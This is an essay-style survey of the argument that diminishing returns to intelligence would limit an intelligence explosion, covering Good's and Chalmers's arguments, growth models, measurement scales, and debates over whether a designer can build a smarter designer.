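# Diminishing returns to intelligence as a limit on an intelligence explosion

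## The intelligence explosion argument and the objection to it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow once AI systems can improve AI systems themselves. Capability here means what a system can do, as measured by tests. Some critics accept that machines may match or outdo people, but argue that the rise would not reinforce itself for long, because each improvement would require more resources than the last or add less capability. Economists call this diminishing returns, meaning that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the one before.

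Recursive self-improvement is the mechanism behind the supposed explosion. It is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones. This loop can run without causing an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" even when people still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly taper off.

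### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out the classic argument in a few lines. In numbered form it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
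4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Line 1 is a definition, and line 2 is hard to dispute. Together they nearly imply line 3, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at designing machines. Line 4 is a much stronger claim. An explosion requires many rounds of design, each with a worthwhile gain, and the first three lines don't establish how large any gain after the first would be. The objection from diminishing returns is to the word "unquestionably", which line 4 uses in place of an argument about the size of those later gains.

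Good had used the same word three years earlier, when he also made a guess about costs. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and that a further small percentage increase in cost would reach "the baby Newton and better". On this guess, improvement becomes cheap at about the human level, whereas according to the objection it becomes expensive there.

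### Chalmers's version and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity* (an older, looser name for an intelligence explosion), the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states the argument as explicit premises, so that an opponent has to say which one fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step. He also makes every premise conditional on the absence of "defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban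 or lack of interest.

Chalmers's step from AI to AI+ assumes that people will reach AI by an "extendible method", one they can easily improve. His step from AI+ to AI++ restates Good's reasoning as an induction. People build a system more intelligent than themselves. Because that system is a better designer than its makers, it can build something more intelligent than anything they could have built, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same then applies to its successor, and so on up to AI++.

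This works only if the steps stay large enough, so Chalmers introduces the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the capability of system x, and G′(x) the capability of the best system x can create. The thesis holds if multiplying G by some factor multiplies G′ by at least that factor. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and can build a system that scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as capable as its makers, so the best system it can build scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121, and the next at least 133. At this rate, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations.

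Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. If the halving continues forever, the gains compound to about 21 percent in total. There is then no explosion, even though every machine in the series is better than its maker, as in Good's third line.

In a discussion of lukeprog's (2011) post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter called harsh diminishing returns the most important weakness in the case for an explosion. A machine with an IQ of 180 may be much better than people at building one with an IQ of 190. But it may not reach 190 sooner than people reached 180, because the harder task may offset its greater skill. The commenter complained that writers on the subject often treat these two claims as one.

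Chalmers points out that his argument doesn't require the proportionality thesis to hold indefinitely. It can hold for just one class of systems, one size of step, and a limited number of generations (he suggests 100), provided that the steps add up to superintelligence. The thesis also doesn't have to be about intelligence itself. It could be about programming ability, if better programmers can build better programmers and if other abilities that people care about rise along with it. To refute him, a critic would therefore have to show that returns fall early or steeply, not just that they must fall eventually.

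Taken together, the argument depends on three conditions:

- Systems well above human level are possible, and people can build the first of them.
- The gain from each generation to the next does not shrink too fast.
- Somebody keeps paying for the next system.

Chalmers is confident that such systems are possible, since he sees little reason to think that human cognition is close to the limits set by physics and computation. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he still finds the proportionality thesis somewhat plausible. He discusses money only briefly, and expects financial resources, like energy, to suffice for many generations. If anything stops the process, he thinks it will most likely be motivation, because people or machines may decline to build a successor that they could build. Few of his early readers took up the point about returns.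 In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to a symposium on his article, Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Elasticity and the types of growth

How fast the loop runs depends on how strongly current AI capability affects the pace of further progress. Economists measure this with elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. If a 1 percent rise in AI capability speeds up AI progress by 1 percent, the elasticity is 1. If it speeds up progress by half a percent, the elasticity is 0.5.

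Ord starts from a standard equation in which the rate of change of capability A equals kA^r. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent r is the elasticity just described. When r is 1, growth is exponential, meaning capability rises by the same percentage each year. When r is between 0 and 1, capability still gains more each year than the year before, but the percentage gain falls. When r is above 1, the percentage gain rises and growth is faster than exponential. The table gives capability at four dates for a system that starts at 1 and at first improves by 10 percent a year.

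| Elasticity (r) | Type of growth | Year 3 | Year 6 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 1.32 | 1.69 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10.00 | 100.00 |

After three years the rows are so close that noisy measurements could hardly distinguish them. In the bottom row capability takes five years to double, then two and a half, then one and a quarter, and reaches infinity at year 10. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to follow such a curve to the end; its defenders mean that it could fit a large part of the growth before other factors take over. He also shows that other equations give faster-than-exponential growth without reaching infinity in a finite time.

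If every generation takes the same time to build, exact proportionality gives exponential growth. Whether that counts as an explosion depends on the rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty. A hyperbolic model in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) produces the same increase in 17.9 months.

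Much also depends on how long the growth lasts. Thorstad warns that rapid growth may not continue, using world population as an example. It grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, however, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

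### The objection from 2011 to 2024

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which further progress in understanding natural systems requires increasingly specialised knowledge and complicated theories. The computer scientist Toby Walsh quotes them in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he argues that AI systems tend to yield easy gains first and harder ones later, so a machine might improve itself forever without passing a fixed level. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a mind is one part of a larger system of body, environment and culture, and that the environment is at present the bottleneck, as quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Thorstad (2024) combines such objections into a general argument against the growth assumptions, citing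 ideas that become harder to find, bottlenecks, physical constraints and performance that improves only weakly with computing power, and adds that Chalmers defends proportionality with a single early example.

These writers do not all deny the same thing. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen concluded that AI would not reach even the human level by 2045, the date that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had given for the singularity. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and rejected only the runaway growth after it, while Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. One can accept the later form of the objection and still expect machines to outdo people at most things.

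Chollet bases his position partly on the record of science. In a separate essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, he contends that scientific progress has been linear although the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially, and he expects a self-improving AI to stagnate for similar reasons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, responded in 2017 with *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. The reply treats recursive self-improvement as only one factor in how fast capability can rise, and cites the rapid gains of programs that play the board game Go, which came about without any self-improving AI. If that is right, weak returns to self-improvement would make an intelligence explosion less likely without ruling out fast progress from other causes.

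The question has become practical because AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and laboratories report that their share is growing. Ord's first examples are a 2016 system that found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, and a 2022 system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which these networks do constantly. By 2026 AI was helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Leading companies now talk of handing over more of the work of designing each system's successor, and both hope and fear that progress will accelerate sharply as a result.

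## What diminishing returns to intelligence can mean

Returns measure how much output an input produces. People who say that the returns to intelligence diminish have had several inputs and outputs in mind, and evidence about one pair may have little bearing on another. Some expect only that each gain will be smaller than the last, while others expect progress to slow or stop.

### Four relations

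The phrase can refer to any of these relations:

- Resources to capability: how much more capable a system becomes when its developers put in more computing power, data or money and keep the same methods.
- Capability to success at tasks: how much more often a more capable system succeeds, or how much longer and harder the tasks are that it can finish.
- Research to better AI: how much a given amount of research, by people or machines, improves the methods.
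- Capability to economic value: how much more the work of a more capable system is worth.

Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, made claims about the first and the last of these in a post called *Three Observations*. He claimed that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each further unit of intelligence then takes a fixed multiple of the resources needed for the one before. If the multiple is ten, three more units take a thousand times the resources. He also claimed that the social and economic value of equal steps in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, and so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. On his account, returns diminish steeply in the first relation and increase in the last. If the multiple is ten, his conclusion holds only if each step is also worth roughly ten times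 as much as the one before. Altman gives no figures for the value of each step, and his company depends on such investment.

Even within the first relation, "diminishing returns" has two uses. As developers enlarge a neural network and its training data, its prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. The curve flattens throughout, so returns have always diminished in the economist's sense. The note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* points out that people who report diminishing returns in scaling mean that results are worse than the curve predicts.

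Value can also level off while capability keeps improving. In *Singularity Skepticism 4*, part of a series for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten models an AI system whose error rate falls exponentially. The system adds no value until it overtakes people, because people do the task better. Then its value rises sharply and soon flattens, since few errors remain to remove. Suppose people err 5 percent of the time and the system's error rate halves every year. Three years after matching people, the system provides seven-eighths of the value that perfect accuracy could add. Felten says the real outcome would probably be somewhat better, because people may use an improved service more and doing one task well may make other tasks more productive.

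Long tasks show how much the choice of output matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) considers a task of many steps that fails if any step is wrong. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is therefore ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this formula to the halving error rates above, with s set at one half.

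| Error rate per step | Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | – | 14 |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 27 |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 1.25 points | 55 |
| 0.625% | 99.375% | 0.625 points | 111 |

Progress seems to be slowing to a stop on a test of single steps, while the length of task that the system can manage doubles with each improvement.

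The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested real language models by giving them a list of common words with a number for each, then showing them one word at a time and asking for a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best of them got the total right less than half the time. Accuracy fell partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, though models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, and the gains from size did not seem to diminish, although four sizes per model family were too few to establish a law. The experiment supports the general point about long tasks, but real models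 don't follow the formula closely.

Research can also yield smaller improvements in AI over time, because each discovery can be made only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Later improvements take more research. This could happen even if extra computing power still improved AI as much as before.

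*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses separate equations for research, capability and economic output. Its model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Efficiency affects its own rate of improvement directly, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. It also does so indirectly, because better algorithms raise capability and more capable AI speeds up research. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of the elasticities of these two steps. If the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs.

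Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capability is 0.9, and the effect of capability on research is 0.8. The total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.12, so progress accelerates even though every elasticity in the sum is below 1. If the effect of efficiency on capability drops to 0.5, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. Diminishing returns in one relation, or even in all of them, are therefore not enough to rule out an explosion.

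A strong feedback loop may also have little effect on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI systems might rapidly get better at a narrow range of abilities, such as optimising AI algorithms, but improve far less at the broader range of work that people pay for.

### Smaller gains, slower growth and a ceiling

Objectors also make claims of different strength. The weakest is that each round of improvement, or each unit of input, adds less than the one before, which is all that "diminishing returns" strictly means. A stronger claim is that growth slows, so capability rises by a smaller percentage each year. The strongest is that capability reaches a ceiling that no amount of further input can raise it past.

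Growth doesn't have to slow down just because each extra unit of input adds less capability. Suppose capability is the square root of computing power. Each extra chip then adds less than the last, but if computing power quadruples every year, capability still doubles every year. Slowing growth doesn't imply a limit either, because capability can rise more and more slowly and still rise without limit. Three toy models from the debate show how much these outcomes differ.

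Walsh uses a halving rule much like Chalmers's, in which each improvement is half the size of the last. A system that starts at 1 and first gains 0.5 goes to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875. After ten rounds it is at 1.999, and it never passes 2. The height of this ceiling depends on the first gain as well as on the halving. A system that started at 1 and first gained 10 would approach 21 under the same rule. Walsh offers the halving as an illustration and cites no measurements for it.

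Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that shrinking gains need not add up to a finite total. His example is the harmonic series, in which the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, yet their sum eventually exceeds any number. A system that starts at 1 passes 2 in the third round, 3 in the tenth and 5 in the 82nd. It needs 12,366 rounds to reach 10 and a 44-digit number of rounds to reach 100.

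The reply shows that diminishing returns need not end in a ceiling. But it is a weak defence of an intelligence explosion unless the rounds are very short (Ord calls the length of a round the generation time). A tenfold gain would take about 1,030 years at one round a month, and about 17 months at one round an hour. Yampolskiy adds that an improving system may also make more important discoveries, in which case the gains might not shrink at all. He considers this just as possible as diminishing returns, but gives no evidence for this.

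In an earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten bases his model on computer chess, where exponential improvement in computers and algorithms had brought only steady gains in playing strength. If designing better machines worked the same way, intelligence would improve at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level. Over a time T, it would grow roughly like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

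Suppose a system gains points each year equal to the base-10 logarithm of its level. It gains 1 point a year at level 10, 2 at level 100, and 3 at level 1,000. Climbing from 10 to 100 takes about 55 years, and climbing from 10 to 1,000 takes about 395. At a steady 10 percent a year, the same climb to 1,000 would take less than 50 years. The yearly gain in points keeps rising, but the percentage gain falls from 10 percent at level 10 to 0.3 percent at level 1,000. Felten considers it very plausible, based on his knowledge of the theory of computation, that machine design has returns of this kind, though he grants that nobody can be sure.

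Some claimed ceilings hold only under stated conditions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites an argument by Zenil that a language model trained on its own output cannot improve without limit unless it keeps receiving outside information or gains the ability to construct symbolic models. An objector who relies on this argument would have to show that future systems will have neither.

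### The problem of scale

All three models assume that intelligence can be measured as a number. According to Ord, this assumption has two problems. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Chollet, for instance, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so measuring it would require dividing capability by the inputs that went into it. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not determine how many points separate one system from the next.

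Chess has a well-established scale, Elo, that illustrates the second problem. A given gap in Elo ratings always means the same odds of winning. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64 percent in a match, counting a draw as half a win, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The table shows a program that gains 50 Elo points a year, roughly the historical rate for chess programs, playing against its version from year 0.

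| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo column rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by about 33 percent a year, while the share of points flattens out. All three columns describe the same program and the same games, so someone could cite the share of points as evidence of diminishing returns or the odds as evidence of an explosion.

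Felten faced this objection when readers pointed out that his straight line in chess could equally be an exponential curve. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he grants the mathematics but defends Elo as the more natural measure. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about AI, and the United States Chess Federation divides players into classes at equal intervals of 200 points. This is a good reason to use Elo for sorting human players, but a poor guide to how much a better machine helps in designing the next one, which is the relation that matters for an explosion. The federation did not choose its classes with that relation in mind.

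A reader named Sami Liedes replied that chess results only establish an order among players, which makes any numerical scale arbitrary. Felten conceded that this might be right for chess but suggested that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. But error rates have a similar problem, because a falling error rate can be presented as shrinking gains in accuracy or as repeated doublings in task length, as the table of long tasks showed.

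Some scales produce diminishing returns whatever system they measure. If a score cannot exceed 100 percent, the improvements in an endless series must shrink towards zero. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) derives diminishing returns for AI coding systems from this property, and acknowledges that the proof fails for an open-ended measure such as transactions per second. It still predicts a plateau on such measures, partly because a system that improves endlessly against a fixed set of tests will end up overfitting to them, but it does not prove this.

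### What survives a change of scale

Some claims about growth don't depend on the scale. Ord compares a measure of capability with its logarithm to see which properties the two share. Growth can be faster than exponential on the original scale but not on the logarithmic one. Suppose capability rises tenfold in the first year, a hundredfold in the second, a thousandfold in the third and ten-thousandfold in the fourth. Starting from 1, it goes to 10, then 1,000, then a million, then ten billion. The base-10 logarithms of these numbers are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10. The logarithm rises by 100% in the third year but only 67% in the fourth, so its growth is slower than exponential.

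A critic and a defender who disagree about whether to measure capability or its logarithm should still agree on whether growth reaches infinity by some fixed date, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. In the hyperbolic example from the previous section, capability reaches 10 in year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99, and becomes infinite at year 10. The logarithms of those three values are 1, 2 and 3, and the logarithm also passes every level before year 10.

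This holds for any two measures that Ord calls similar, meaning that if either grows without bound, so does the other. Some measures are not similar. His example is the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system fails at 5 percent of its tasks, and its developers cut that rate by one percentage point a year. At first it averages one failure in 20 tasks, then one in 25, 33, 50 and 100. In the fifth year it stops failing, and the average interval between failures becomes infinite. The interval has grown hyperbolically, although reliability only rose in equal steps from 95 to 100 percent. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for a singularity that arises only from the choice of measure.

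Ord applies the point to the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack other abilities, such as learning continually or from few examples. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it, has a similar weakness. Ord doubts that even an unlimited amount would let current methods master fields in which no one can automatically check whether an answer is good.

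Whether there is a ceiling can also depend on the scale. Reliability cannot exceed 100 percent, but the time between failures has no maximum. A ceiling on a test score may therefore be a poor guide to how much more a system could achieve on longer tasks. Some ceilings remain when the scale changes. If play cannot get better than perfect, the odds of winning have a maximum, and so does Elo, which is based on the logarithm of those odds.

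### What would make the objection testable

To be testable, the objection has to specify the input and the output, the scale for each, and what is assumed to stay fixed. It also has to identify which of the three claims it makes and over what range of capability. Walsh clearly claims that the total is bounded, but he expressly sets aside how to measure intelligence. Felten is more specific about chess, where he makes the inputs and the scale explicit, but his argument is about machine design, for which he offers an analogy and no data.

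Researchers can avoid part of the measurement problem by choosing outputs with physical units. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures improvement per unit of resources on a fixed mix of tasks at a fixed level of performance, and does not treat the result as a universal measure of intelligence. Algorithmic efficiency can also be measured without judging how intelligent a model is, by holding performance constant and counting the computing power needed to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues report that, by one such measure, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

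Tadepalli uses this kind of output to define returns as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A return of 0.8 means that twice the research makes the algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient, and a return of 1.2 makes them about 2.3 times as efficient. If AI systems do the research, more efficient algorithms also supply more research labour. Each doubling therefore supplies more than enough labour for the next one if the return is above 1, and too little if it is below 1.

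The ratio also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the overall level of AI technology. Tadepalli notes that this level has no natural unit, so one analyst might record it as A and another as A squared. The second analyst's values for how fast efficiency rises with technology and how fast ideas become harder to find would both be half the first's, so both analysts would get the same ratio. Tadepalli defines a matching return for capability, based on the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and finds that an explosion from better software alone requires both the ratio and this return to exceed 1. An objector can therefore say which of the two will fall short, and measuring it above 1 would count against the claim.

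Such a measurement would still apply only to the range it covered. Ord shows that whether growth runs to infinity depends on the whole course of the process, and weak returns in one stretch can be followed by strong returns, or the reverse. He would take an elasticity below 1 as some evidence against an explosion, and a trend in the elasticity as further evidence. He expects that if the true value is close to the threshold, measurements as rough as today's will hardly be able to show which side it is on.

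## Whether people can build a system smarter than themselves

The returns to AI research matter for an intelligence explosion only if people can first build a machine that designs machines better than they do. Some critics think that no designer can build a better designer than itself, whatever the budget. Others accept that it is possible in principle but doubt that current methods, which rely heavily on human writing, can do it.

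### The maker argument

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She held that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her remark suggests a general argument:

1. Whatever a machine does comes from what its makers put into it.
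2. Makers can put in only what they already have.
3. A machine therefore cannot be more intelligent than its makers.

The argument works only if "put in" means the same thing in both premises. If it means everything that shapes the machine, including a learning rule and the experience the machine applies it to, then the first premise is true but the second is false, because people can write a rule without having what it will produce. If it means only what the makers know or can do, then the second premise is true, but the first is false of any machine that learns from something other than its makers.

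Later versions of the argument are about whether a system can understand itself. The LessWrong post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* asks whether any level of intelligence can handle its own complexity, and says that many people cannot handle even the complexity of a worm's brain. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) similarly points out that squirrels cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works. He suggests that the intelligence needed to understand a system may grow exponentially with the system's complexity, so a machine could become unable to understand itself as it improves. He calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron in tall tales who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

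These versions assume that makers have to understand what they make. Evolution is a counterexample. As Chalmers argues, it produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight of its own, so people, who have both, should be able to produce it much faster. He grants that an opponent could attribute evolution's success to enormous luck or to a history too complex to repeat. That reply might show that AI is hard to build, but it wouldn't show that a maker must already have what it makes.

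In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann was puzzled that machines seemed able to make only simpler machines, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex ones. He proposed that there is a critical size below which a machine can make only things less complex than itself, and above which it can make machines as complex or more so. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) revive the idea for self-improving AI in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They acknowledge that von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, though he was sure that the threshold had to do with self-reproduction. If so, people are presumably already above it, since they reproduce.

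### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, asked in a 1952 paper whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to an editor's introduction to Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he concluded that it could if it uses information from its own experience. In that case, the machine's true designer is the person together with the environment.

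Ashby's 1956 essay proposes a method for building a machine smarter than its designers. He compares the designers to a stoker, who keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Ashby imagines a medieval engineer insisting that no machine worked by a man can give out more work than the man puts in. The stoker doesn't violate the conservation of energy, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the coal. Ashby thought designers could amplify intelligence in a similar way. He treated intelligence as the ability to select, because a noisy vacuum tube can generate any number of new ideas and the skill lies in throwing out the wrong ones.

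Selection can be measured in bits. A choice among N options supplies log₂ N bits, so a choice between two supplies one bit. In Ashby's example, a man who knows two plumbers decides which to call, a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The man's one-bit choice thus led to a much larger selection. Similarly, a designer who builds a machine to generate a million random candidates and keep the best gets about 20 bits of selection without having thought of the winning candidate. The designer has to supply only a source of candidates and a way to test which are better.

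Ashby had already built such a machine, the Homeostat, from four connected boxes, each with a needle. It tried settings from a table of about 300,000 random combinations and stopped only when all four needles were stable at the centre. Ashby had specified what counted as success, but he did not know which settings would achieve it.

Random search of this kind has steeply diminishing returns. Suppose candidate quality follows a bell curve, and we measure the best candidate by how many standard deviations it is above the average.

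| Candidates tried | Selection | Expected quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 bits | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 6.1 |
| 1 trillion | 40 bits | 7.1 |

Each row requires a thousand times as much as the one above it and adds less. Ashby's example is a trigonometric equation of 13 symbols, each of which could be any of 50. A machine that checked a million 13-symbol sequences per second would need nearly 400 million years to check them all.

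Ashby devotes half of the essay to this problem, and his most powerful remedy is to select each part of a design separately. A design with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 10^2000 possible combinations, far too many to search. If each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Search is also faster when small changes to a design have small effects, because the searcher can keep moving in whichever direction brings improvement. Ashby believed that many social and economic problems could be split up in these ways, but he gave no measurements and conceded that the time needed would have to be studied case by case.

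### Programs that beat their designers

Games soon provided examples. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that after eight to ten hours of machine play, his checkers program had learned to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a position. He did not know how much weight each feature deserved, and the program learned the weights by playing.

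In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, based on a lecture from the same year, the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out that checkers and chess have no complete theory, so machine players must rely on incomplete evaluations of positions. He believed that machines could exceed some of their designers' limitations. Samuel disagreed in a published reply, insisting that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. This is true if "put in" includes the learning procedure and its consequences, but in that sense the maker argument is compatible with a program beating its maker, as Samuel's had done.

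DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, needed even less from people. It started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Transcendence* that it far surpassed earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. The post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* had asked why no learning algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. A later comment on the post replies that one now has, depending on what counts as teaching itself.

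Neither program's designers had to be able to play as well as the program, because the rules decide who has won. A beginner can recognise checkmate against a grandmaster without being able to bring it about. Ashby's method exploits this gap between recognising success and achieving it. But games are narrow, and a program that plays better chess than its designers cannot do their job of designing programs.

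### Chalmers's extendible method

Chalmers argues for the general case in his step from human-level AI to AI+, which is more intelligent than any person. The step relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend the method.
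3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. If there is AI, there will therefore soon be AI+, unless something like a war or a ban intervenes.

The second and third premises follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers defends it by going through the possible routes to AI.

| Route | Extendible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Biological reproduction | Not at present | Better reproduction does not yield more intelligent children, though genetic engineering might |
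| Brain emulation (simulating a brain neuron by neuron) | Not by itself | Past a certain point, a more exact copy is no more intelligent |
| Direct programming | Yes | People have been able to improve almost every program yet written |
| Machine learning | Yes | Developers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training |
| Artificial evolution | Yes | Developers can improve the evolutionary algorithm and run it for longer |

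A method that is not extendible might still lead to one that is. Emulated brains could run on faster hardware, and researchers could modify them or study them to learn how intelligence works. Chalmers also describes people enhancing their own brains instead of building AI, but he expects the biological core to limit how far this can go.

Chalmers considers two objections to the claim that people can build a system smarter than themselves. The first is that human intelligence might be at a limit, either because nothing can be more intelligent or because it is at a local peak from which no easy path leads higher. The second is that people's capacity to create intelligence might run out at exactly the human level. He finds neither very plausible, and the second would be quite a coincidence. Prinz (2013) calls Chalmers's reasoning problematic but puts more weight on the worry that human life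 may end before anyone builds such a system.

Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which Chalmers counts as an extendible method. His argument is weaker on cost, since the word "easily" assumes that extending the method will be affordable. In judging machine learning extendible, he also doesn't address the possibility that a method that depends on human examples might improve readily up to the human level and then stop.

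### Mahoney's limit on self-improving programs

A mathematical version of the maker argument measures what a program contains by its Kolmogorov complexity. *Complexity and Intelligence* defines this, for any pattern, as the size of the shortest program that produces it. Yampolskiy reports a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney about the complexity of self-improving programs. Mahoney defines a goal as a function that scores a program's output. He calls a program recursively self-improving if, on a special input, it outputs a successor that does better on the goal, and the successor outputs a better one in turn, without end. He proved that the complexity of the nth program in such a series grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

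If each program in a series writes the next, anyone who has the first program can recreate the nth by running the series n steps. A full description of the nth program therefore needs only the first program and the number n. The number one million takes 20 binary digits to write, so a million generations of self-improvement add only about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text. Yampolskiy concludes that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

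Yampolskiy also mentions the stronger claim that a machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. *Re: Is there a model for RSI?* (McCabe, 2008) quotes a counterexample that Peter de Blanc gave on a mailing list, in which a machine copies itself but raises a model number by one in each copy. The series contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many machines have descriptions below any given length, so some of the later ones must be more complex than the first. The higher model number does not make them any smarter, which shows that this kind of complexity has little to do with intelligence.

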